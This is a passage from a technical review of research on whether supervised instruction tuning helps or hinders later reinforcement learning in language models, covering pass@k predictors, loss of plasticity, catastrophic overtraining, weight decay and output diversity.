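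Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times for each recipe and reported the best score, which hides how much the runs varied. They also limited the models to about 8,000 tokens throughout, which may have disadvantaged models that learned to write long solutions.

Kang and colleagues list DeepSeek among those who consider SFT necessary before RL. That overstates DeepSeek's position, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT and later added it largely to make the reasoning readable.

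### Two better predictors

The first alternative predictor is held-out loss, the quantity that SFT minimises, measured on worked solutions that the researchers kept out of training. If a model trains on the same examples too many times, it assigns less probability to solutions it hasn't seen, so its held-out loss rises. Its benchmark score can keep improving at the same time, so the score alone doesn't reveal the problem.

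The second is pass@k at a large $k$. Suppose two models both average 30% on 100 problems. One always solves the same 30 and never solves the rest, while the other solves 60 half the time. Their pass@64 scores are 30% and almost exactly 60%. GRPO learns from problems that a model answers sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, so it has 60 to learn from with the second model and none with the first.

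Kang and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked models by their eventual score after RL. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order was exactly right:

| What the researchers varied | Starting model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
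| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

You can't use held-out loss to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because a model usually does better on held-out solutions that resemble its own training data. Pass@64 avoids this problem but requires many answers to every question, and the researchers generated 256 for each.

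Both measures were clearly better predictors than the SFT score, but each row is based on only 10 to 17 trained models. The researchers also left Qwen3-4B-Base out of these tests because its final scores were so close together. The measures worked for two instruct models, but the study doesn't show whether they work for a base model.

### RL during pre-training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a one-billion-parameter base model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from high-quality maths text, and saved checkpoints from very early in training. From each checkpoint they ran direct RL, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, continuing until the scores levelled off. SFT used one worked solution per problem, while RL used only the final answers, with a small reward for correct formatting.

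After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL, and it beat SFT alone on pass@1. A standard rule of thumb recommends pre-training a model of this size on about twice as many tokens.

The results from checkpoints before 10 billion tokens are less dependable. Some RL runs from these checkpoints didn't improve at all, while others that differed only in random seed did. A companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the team ran four seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best. In one pair of runs, the good and bad seeds earned almost the same reward during training and differed only on new problems.

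Direct RL did worse on MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. It improved on the base checkpoints by 5 to 10 points, but always scored below SFT followed by RL.

Bansal and colleagues tried to close this gap. A four-billion-parameter model pre-trained on the same text scored higher before RL but gained no more from it. When they added 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training, direct RL matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL. The extra text included about 1.1 billion tokens of worked solutions to problems like those in MATH, so the model had in effect received some of its SFT during pre-training.

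More attempts per problem probably wouldn't have helped. In a separate experiment on school maths, RL with 5 attempts per problem reached about the same score as RL with 64, even on problems the model rarely solved.

### Does RL widen or narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions on pass@$k$ at large $k$, which suggests that RL makes a model more reliable on a narrower set of problems. Bansal and colleagues argue that the narrowing comes from SFT. In their example on GSM8K, SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The RL that followed raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Direct RL from the same checkpoint, without SFT, raised both.

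They suggest that a model that has already seen worked solutions to the same problems mostly refines those solutions during RL, while a model without them has to find its own. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by using different problems for SFT and RL.

The narrowing is a small loss after a large gain from SFT, so the model still solves far more problems than it did before either stage. On GSM8K, direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached about the same pass@32 from 10 billion tokens on, so the full pipeline didn't end up with a narrower range than direct RL.

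SFT can't easily explain Yue and colleagues' result either, because their maths experiments also applied RL to base models without SFT first. Bansal and colleagues stopped at a $k$ of 32, so they could have missed a crossover at a larger $k$. Their small, briefly trained model also had more left to learn than the models Yue and colleagues used.

More varied SFT data changed the results. The dataset contains about 23 worked solutions for each problem. When the researchers used all of them, SFT alone reached higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct RL, and adding RL afterwards gave the best pass@1 of any method. Direct RL therefore has the advantage when good solutions are scarce. But outside maths, SFT lowered the average on six general benchmarks by four to eight points, while direct RL left it almost unchanged.

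Bansal and colleagues also combined the two methods by averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step. Among methods with one solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 but a lower pass@1 than direct RL. They note that such combinations need a fair comparison. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that several earlier combinations seemed better than ordinary SFT followed by RL only because errors in the training software had weakened the SFT baselines.

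### What the base model has to know

It is hard to tell what a model already knows when its pre-training data come from the web. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial word problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and pre-trained the models on problems that need 2 to 10. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

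On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The model could already solve nearly all of them given enough attempts, so RL only made it more reliable. When RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved before and which weren't in the RL training. RL on problems that were too hard helped much less.

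This could also explain why researchers disagree about whether RL teaches anything new. Standard maths benchmarks resemble material the model saw in pre-training, so RL on them may add little at large $k$, whether or not SFT came first.

A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When none or only 0.1% of the pre-training problems used the second setting, RL didn't transfer the skill to it. When 1% did, all of them simple two-operation problems, RL extended the model's ability in that setting to problems with up to 20 operations. RL evidently depends on some pre-training exposure to the new setting, but a small amount may be enough.

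The closest the study came to SFT was mid-training, in which the model learned to predict the text of worked problems with 11 to 14 operations before RL on the same range. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Spending 20% of the computation on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but problems with 15 to 20 operations benefited from a much larger RL share.

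So learning from worked examples can prepare a model for RL without using up its room to improve. But these examples were unusually suitable because they were slightly beyond what the model could do and matched the RL problems. General instruction tuning matches the task much less closely and would probably help less.

### An SFT checkpoint that still improved

In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) successfully applied RL to Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT, a checkpoint that had already been through general instruction tuning but not preference training. They chose it because its training data was public, which let them check that their own documents and questions didn't overlap with it.

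INFUSER trains two copies of the same model. The first reads a passage from a science textbook and writes questions and answers about it. The second attempts each question eight times and learns by RL, with a reward for matching the first copy's answer.

The question writer also learns by RL, and its reward depends on whether a question would be useful to the other copy. To estimate this, the researchers compare the direction in which training on the new question would move the other copy's weights with the direction that would improve accuracy on 800 fixed science questions. The closer the two directions, the larger the reward, so the writer isn't rewarded for difficulty alone.

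The Olmo checkpoint gained 5.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.6 on SuperGPQA, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. INFUSER beat a version of itself in which the question writer didn't learn on 10 of 13 benchmarks. That version still improved general reasoning but scored below the original checkpoint on one medical and one coding benchmark. The choice of training problems therefore affected how much an instruction-tuned model could gain.

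With the same method, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 6.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 7.2 on SuperGPQA. These gains were slightly larger than Olmo's, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to SFT. Chen and colleagues didn't train Olmo's base model this way, so their experiment shows that general SFT left room for RL but not whether the base model had more.

### When SFT helps and when it hurts

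The base model's existing ability seems to matter most. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work that found SFT helps later RL mainly when the base model is weak, and can hurt when the model is already strong. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, in which the model needed SFT for competition problems but not for school maths. It would also explain why SFT often failed to help Qwen3-4B-Base, if that model had already learned similar material.

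But whether a weak model benefits may depend on the kind of examples. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews experiments with artificial tasks in which RL led to success on unfamiliar problems when the preceding SFT had taught the basic skills separately. When SFT had used complete solutions instead, the model handled unfamiliar problems poorly even after RL. Complete solutions did work on MATH, where the test problems resembled the training problems. The choice between the two kinds of examples may matter more for a truly new task.

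The number of passes is the easiest of these factors to control. One or two passes did little harm in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, but eight were too many. Two passes over fewer examples often beat one pass over more, so a team with little data needn't avoid repeating it. Liu and colleagues treat the failure of RL after SFT as a problem of plasticity.

Changing the SFT method can also reduce the harm. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that entropy falls rapidly during ordinary SFT on maths. Its method keeps entropy higher at important points in the reasoning, while leaving factual tokens nearly certain. Models trained this way improved more during the RL that followed, which suggests that SFT doesn't necessarily use up a model's capacity for RL.

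Someone choosing between a base model and an official instruct model usually can't find out how many times the developers repeated their SFT examples or how varied the examples were, but they can sample many answers from each model on the new task before running RL. Bansal and colleagues found that base checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 predicted the final accuracy of instruct models. None of these studies used pass@k to choose between a base model and its own instruct version. A fair test would have to include a few examples in the base model's prompt to show the expected answer format.

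## Does instruction tuning cause loss of plasticity?

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of RL after heavy SFT to loss of plasticity, meaning that the weights have become less able to improve. Their experiment is good evidence that 32 passes over the same examples can make RL less effective. But developers normally use far less repetition, and Liu and colleagues didn't run RL on the base model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a normal amount of SFT does any harm. Long pre-training can also make a model harder to train further, so a base model isn't necessarily more plastic than an instruction-tuned one.

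### Networks that stop learning

The idea of loss of plasticity comes from research on networks that learn one task after another. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used pictures from 1,000 categories to build a very long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new pictures from that pair, and then trained it on the next pair, starting from its current weights.

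The tasks stay about equally hard, so falling scores mean that the networks are learning less well. The networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no intermediate layers.

Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting. A network that had forgotten would do badly if it went back to cats and houses. In this experiment, each score is for the task the network had just practised, so the scores don't measure forgetting.

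Earlier training can help for a long time before it starts to hurt. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 categories, starting with five and adding five at a time. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. The first network did better initially, but its relative performance began to decline after about 40 categories, and it ended 5% behind. Performance can also decline when the task and surroundings stay the same. A simulated ant that learned to walk by RL improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

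Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, list four changes inside a network that earlier studies have linked to loss of plasticity:

- Inactive units. A unit is one of the small components that make up a layer. If its output is nearly always zero, it contributes little, and training has little effect on the weights that feed it.
- Growing weights. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.
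- Low-rank features. Rank measures how many different signals the units carry. A hundred units that all rise and fall together carry only one.
- A sharp loss surface. The loss rises steeply when the weights move slightly, so an update of ordinary size can overshoot.

A penalty on large weights kept the network improving over at least 5,000 picture tasks. Resetting a tiny share of little-used units at every step worked even better.

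### Two passes compared with 32

Liu and colleagues began with EvoLM-4B, a base model whose pre-training text didn't contain the test problems. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 maths examples and saved checkpoints after two and 32 passes. They kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay (a standard technique that keeps weights small), so that excessive SFT would have its full effect. They then trained both checkpoints with the same RL, using GRPO with eight answers to each problem.

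By the 32nd pass, the model had nearly memorised the examples. Its average training loss was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.8% for each token of an example solution. After two passes, the loss had been 0.111, which corresponds to a probability of about 89%. Entropy had also fallen from 0.184 to 0.024.

The table shows average scores before and after RL. "Other subjects" covers three multiple-choice tests, and the overall score is the mean of the maths and other-subject averages. DFT is a version of SFT that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

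| Training before RL | Overall, before RL | Maths, after RL | Other subjects, after RL | Overall, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 passes | 9.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| SFT, 32 passes | 10.0 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| DFT, 32 passes | 8.5 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| SFT, 32 passes, then repair | 5.4 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |

The model with 32 passes scored slightly higher than the one with two after SFT but 2.1 points lower after RL, so the score after SFT was again a poor guide to the score after RL. The model with 32 passes could still learn, though. Its score on GSM8K, the school word problems, rose from 31.7% to 45.2%, while the other model's rose from 28.1% to 51.6%. The classifiers in the picture experiment lost far more of their ability to learn.

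During RL, the over-trained model had much larger gradients, but its weights moved less. This can happen because AdamW, the optimizer used here, divides the recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size. A weight whose gradient is +1 at every step moves steadily, while one whose gradient alternates between +10 and −10 hardly moves, because the average is close to zero. So the over-trained model's gradients may have been large but inconsistent, which would fit Liu and colleagues' description of the model as sitting in a sharp region of the loss surface. The model's low entropy could also have given RL less to learn from, without any change in the weights' capacity to improve.

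The comparison is well controlled in that the two checkpoints differ only in how long SFT lasted. But it has no run in which RL starts from EvoLM-4B without SFT, so two passes of SFT may have helped RL, harmed it slightly or made no difference. Someone choosing between a base model and an instruct model would learn more from that run than from comparing two passes with 32. The paper also gives no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much the final scores would vary if the researchers repeated the RL.

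### Moving the weights back

The repair in the table's last row has two steps. The first averages the over-trained weights with the base weights, which halves every change that SFT made. İrsoy and colleagues mixed base and instruct models in a similar way.

The second step resets a small number of units to their base values. To choose them, the researchers run the base model and the over-trained model on the same example solutions and pick out the tokens where the two models' entropy differs most. These are mostly connecting words in the reasoning, not facts or calculations. At each of these tokens, the researchers estimate how much each unit contributed to the score of the token in the example. In the simplest case, if a unit's activation is 2.0 and its output weights add 0.3 to that score for each 1.0 of activation, the unit contributes 0.6. The researchers reset the 1% of units that contributed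 most at any of these tokens.

Mixing accounts for most of the improvement. By itself it raised the overall score after RL from 14.9 to 17.0, the same as for the model with two passes, and the reset added another 0.5. That extra 0.5 may not be reliable. Resetting 0.5% of the units at each token gave 16.7, slightly worse than no reset, and resetting 4% gave 15.6. The researchers tried these settings on the same benchmarks they report, which favours whichever setting happened to do best.

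The repaired model's small lead over the model with two passes comes entirely from the multiple-choice tests. In maths it scored slightly lower, at 19.7 against 20.0. Its multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, it scored 12.9%, about half of what guessing would give. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, it scored 6.9%. Badly formatted answers could explain scores this low, so some of the improvement on these tests may not reflect better knowledge or reasoning.

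The repaired model also gained by far the most from RL, 12.1 points, but this was partly because the repair had first cut its score from 10.0 to 5.4.

Finally, Liu and colleagues applied the repair to the checkpoint with two passes. Its overall score after RL rose from 17.0 to 17.6, which they take as a sign that even moderate SFT causes some rigidity. But its maths score fell from 20.0 to 18.9, and only the multiple-choice scores rose. Moving the weights towards the base model may simply have restored some general ability, as mixing did without further training in İrsoy and colleagues' experiments. If moderate SFT had made the model less able to improve at maths, the repair should have raised its maths score.

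### Retail and airline agents

The second experiment in the same paper used τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and calls tools to handle requests. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on trajectories from a larger Qwen model, again with one moderately trained and one over-trained version, and then ran RL. All of the agent training used the Retail tasks. These are the scores after RL:

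| Training before RL | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate SFT | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Excessive SFT | 70.3 | 19.9 |
| Excessive DFT | 75.3 | 12.2 |
| Excessive SFT, then repair | 77.0 | 17.5 |

The over-trained model scored eight points lower than the moderately trained one on Retail but 3.8 points higher on Airline, although the paper's text reports that it did worse on both. The text also reports that the repaired model matched or beat the moderately trained one on both, but the repaired model was still 1.3 points behind on Retail and did not have the best score on either.

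The over-trained agent did best on Airline, which is the better test of how well the skill carries over because the agents had never trained on it. All the Airline scores are low, and again there are no error bars, so they aren't good evidence that excessive SFT helps. But they don't show harm either, so the evidence for harm in agentic tasks comes from one test.

The researchers call the starting model Qwen3-8B and used its chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's, so it was apparently the post-trained release and not the base version. If so, the repair that raised the Retail score from 70.3 to 77.0 moved the weights back towards an instruct model. The harm would then have come from many passes over a narrow set of trajectories, on top of general instruction tuning that still left room for good results. How much room is unclear, because the paper doesn't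 give the agents' scores before RL.

### When more pre-training makes tuning harder

More pre-training can make a model perform worse after instruction tuning. Springer and colleagues instruction-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and chose the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving as it saw more text. But after tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens followed instructions up to 3% less well than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was roughly level with one that had seen half as much text. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and didn't find it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

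The lower score for following instructions is at least partly a failure to learn, since the tuning was meant to teach that skill. The lower benchmark scores reflect forgetting. When the researchers taught the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pre-training led to better scores on the image tasks but a larger loss of older skills.

Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, and the damage grew with the number of pre-training tokens. A simplified two-layer network shows why this might happen. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the $n$-th feature has strength $\sigma_n$, the network has $d$ inputs, and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, then learning that feature changes the loss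 after noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 can lower the loss by up to 0.24, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises the loss by at least 0.06, because the noise disturbs the new feature more than the feature helps. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so more training makes the noisy network worse.

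The OLMo-1B result is confounded by the learning rate, which developers usually lower during pre-training. The later checkpoints therefore had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. Springer and colleagues removed the learning-rate difference in models of 15 to 90 million parameters by lowering the rate to zero in every run. With the 30-million-parameter model and the best learning rate for each of six new tasks, extended pre-training eventually worsened results on the task itself in two cases and predictions of ordinary web text in four, so forgetting was again the more common problem.

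### A lower learning rate and a sharper surface

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is a main cause and not just a nuisance. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is $hw$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

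$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta h w = (1-\eta h)\,w.$$

This moves $w$ towards the minimum at zero only if $\eta h$ is below 2. If it is above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last. Training therefore can't settle in places where $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises that limit from 2,000 to 20,000, and the model can settle somewhere much sharper. If fine-tuning then uses a larger rate, its steps may be too big for the new surroundings. (Language models use more complicated optimizers, so the limit applies only loosely.)

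Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of their models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, had a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell only near the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose quickly. In SmolLM3, forgetting after SFT also jumped at that point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The fall in the learning rate may not be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared in small models whose learning rate always ended at zero.

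They interpret a sharper model as more plastic because it learns new features and loses old ones more readily. Liu and colleagues interpret sharpness in nearly the opposite way, arguing that a sharp surface makes a model harder to train with RL. Both could be right if sharpness makes a model easy to change but hard to improve. In any case, finding that an instruct model is sharper than its base would not show that it had lost the ability to learn.

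High learning rates may also help explain why direct tuning often damages instruct models' existing skills. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them at points where they had learned the training examples equally well. The models trained at higher rates had forgotten more. A researcher who fine-tunes an instruct model at too high a rate could therefore mistake avoidable forgetting for an inability to adapt. However, Rofin and colleagues measured only training loss on the new examples, so we can't tell from their results which rate works best on new problems.

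### A worse base model that learns better

Developers can influence how well a base model will adapt. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed the strength of weight decay during pre-training. After the ordinary update, weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma_t \lambda\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weight before the step, $\theta'_t$ is the weight after the ordinary update, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1 removes 0.01% of a weight at each step. A $\lambda$ of 1 removes 0.1%.

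The pre-trained models had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on tasks that included six kinds of step-by-step reasoning. For the four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a $\lambda$ of 1.0 gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3.

In that longer run, the model with the lowest validation loss after pre-training was not the best one to fine-tune. The model with the default decay had a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 and 2.706 for the models with decays of 0.3 and 1.0, but both of those models did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

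Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the score after fine-tuning, which isn't quite the same as the ability to learn. Their models with strong weight decay also had better-organised internal representations, from which a simple linear classifier could identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately. The researchers point out that such a model may just start fine-tuning from a better place. A high final score could therefore reflect a head start, faster learning or both, as it could for an instruct model.

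Strong weight decay also roughly halved the rank of one set of attention matrices, which control how much each token draws on the others, yet the models did better after fine-tuning. Lower rank is one of the usual signs of lost plasticity, but in this part of a network it evidently doesn't have to mean lower plasticity. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the work, leaves open whether the benefit of strong weight decay extends to much larger models or to models trained with a lot of RL.

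### How long it takes at larger sizes

If larger models lose plasticity later, most developers may never have to worry about it. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether they do in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* by training models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each language, then returned to English after Russian, the last of the eight.

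After each cycle of training on other languages, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and recorded how fast its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so every test started from a model that had never been trained on Vietnamese. Training on other languages made the models learn Vietnamese faster at first, then slower. The slowdown began after the first cycle for the 5-million-parameter model and after the seventh for an 83-million-parameter model.

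They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion parameters, $T$ is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion it is about 1,800, or 9 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8.

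These extrapolations fit Springer and colleagues' results, in which a 1-billion-parameter model had trouble after about 2.5 trillion tokens of pre-training and 7-billion-parameter models had none by 3 trillion. Developers now train on many more tokens. Llama 3 8B was pre-trained on 15 trillion, and the formula predicts that a model of that size starts to decline at about 10 trillion. If the formula holds, the base version may have begun to lose plasticity before anyone instruction-tuned it.

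That assumption is very uncertain, since the largest model in the study had 314 million parameters. The formula also predicts when the decline begins but not how severe it becomes, and the researchers describe the effect as relatively small. The effect was hard to separate from differences between the languages, because a model just trained on English learned Vietnamese better than one just trained on Japanese.

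Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so constantly switching languages, which is an unusual way to train, wasn't the only cause. The decline was slower with the mixture in at least one of them. The 27-million-parameter model trained on 475 billion tokens of the mixture before it became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when it switched between languages.

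Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of the usual signs of plasticity loss tracked the decline reliably. They counted a unit as inactive if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were inactive. Yet in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank on average between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its learning got worse.

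### Same rewards, different learning

The studies so far vary how much a model trains, which changes many things at once. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, changed one narrow feature of earlier training and measured how fast the model learned afterwards. The design comes from an experiment with pairs of dogs. Both dogs in a pair received the same electric shocks, but only one could end them by pressing its panel. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape a shock.

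Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a text game in which it chose A or B twice. The first copy received a reward 90% of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The second, or "yoked", copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different symbols.

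The copies with control learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the test period, they gained 4.0 points more than their yoked partners. The result held for eight other starting checkpoints and for a model about three times the size. After 16 updates the two groups had reached about the same level, so control affected only how quickly they learned.

Random rewards could have caused the difference by damaging the yoked copies. To test this, Schulz trained reference copies that received no rewards from the first game. The yoked copies gained 0.6 points more than the reference copies (95% interval −0.2 to 1.5), so there was little sign of damage. The copies with control gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies, so control had improved their learning.

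Practice explains much of this in the first experiment. The copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while the yoked copies gave it in 634. Schulz therefore trained other copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, without the game's rewards. This is essentially SFT, and it gave a benefit of 3.4 points over the reference copies, nearly as large as the benefit from RL. In this small setting, training a model to imitate consistent answers made it faster at learning something new.

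To remove the difference in what the copies practiced, a second experiment trained both on the same prewritten answers and gave each two rewards for every eight rounds. One copy's rewards always followed the answer B then A, while the other's fell on random rounds. The first copy then learned a three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points on average. Schulz notes that control itself may not be essential, because the first copy's training also pushed it consistently in one direction.

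Schulz reset the optimizer before the new task and standardised the scale of the weights in the layers that had been training, so leftover optimizer settings and simple weight growth can't explain the difference. The difference also wasn't visible in the copies' scores before the new task. For two of the four answers the new game could require, the copies with control started behind their partners but overtook them within four updates.

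Button games are very different from the reasoning tasks people care about, and Schulz trained only part of each model. But the results show that some kinds of post-training can increase plasticity, so post-training doesn't necessarily use it up gradually. The results also suggest that the quality of the feedback matters. Instruction tuning with a noisy grader, whose rewards depended only loosely on the answers, might help later learning less, though Schulz didn't test intermediate levels of noise.

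### Ordinary instruct models

Instruction tuning is short compared with pre-training, but it could still make later learning harder. Thirty-two passes over 100,000 examples is also tiny beside trillions of tokens, and it was enough to reduce the gains from RL. Repetition may matter more than the total amount of training, and developers rarely repeat their general SFT data that often. However, they also add preference training and RL, and only Schulz's experiments with small games tested how those stages affect later learning.

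A severe loss of plasticity in released instruct models would be hard to reconcile with results from earlier sections. Qwen3-8B improved at programming when the example solutions suited its style, and Wu and colleagues' instruct models made large gains on questions about charts. A mild loss would be much easier to miss, because an instruct model's higher initial performance could hide it. Such a loss might explain the base model's lead among Jin and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter search agents, but nobody has shown that it does.

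Researchers could test this more directly by training the published Olmo 3 base, SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints on the same new task, using the best learning rate for each, until their scores levelled off. If the later checkpoints levelled off at lower scores, the results would also show at which stage the loss of plasticity began.

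## What else could explain a base model's advantage?

A base model can finish ahead of its instruct version even if both sets of weights are equally able to improve. The instruct model's answers may be so similar that RL has little to compare. It may also have forgotten something the task needs, or lose points for the format of its answers. Similar answers are the most plausible of these explanations where the base model wins after RL, though instruct models' answers still seem varied enough for them to learn. Forgetting affects factual knowledge more than reasoning, and format problems seem to have held back base models more often than instruct models.

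### RL needs a mixture of right and wrong answers

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and GRPO samples a group of $G$ independent answers to it. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$, and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group contains both is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

In an unmixed group every advantage is zero, so correctness gives the model nothing to learn from.

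Two models with the same average accuracy of 50% can get mixed groups at very different rates. With $G = 8$, a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt gets a mixed group $1 - 2/256$, or about 99%, of the time. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets no mixed groups.

Training also loses many groups at less extreme success rates. With eight answers per group, 57% of groups contain both right and wrong answers at a success rate of 10% or 90%, but only 8% do at 1% or 99%. Sampling 64 answers would raise that 8% to 47%, using eight times the compute, but no group size helps with a problem the model never solves.

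An instruct model that keeps giving the same answer could therefore gain little from RL even if its weights could still learn. Researchers could test this by choosing training problems separately for each model so that both get the same share of mixed groups. If the base model's advantage then disappeared, the likely cause would be a shortage of mixed groups rather than a loss of plasticity, which should leave the advantage in place.

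SFT can also help test whether base models' advantage comes from instruct models' narrow outputs or from a loss of plasticity, meaning that their weights have become harder to improve. SFT supplies the answers, so narrow outputs shouldn't matter much, but a loss of plasticity should still impair learning. In the direct comparisons so far, base models have mostly outperformed instruct models after RL but not after SFT. This fits narrow outputs better than a general loss of plasticity, although an instruct model's head start could hide a small loss.

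### How much variety instruction tuning removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from school maths to story writing, and used a second model to judge how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL. These are the average shares of the base model's variety that remained, in percent:

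| Models | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

The 62% for Instruct is surprising because its SFT started from the Think model, which had already fallen to 38%. Training on broader data, with answers from several sources instead of two teacher models, restored a good part of the lost variety. More training can evidently make a narrow model less narrow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrowing leaves the weights stuck.

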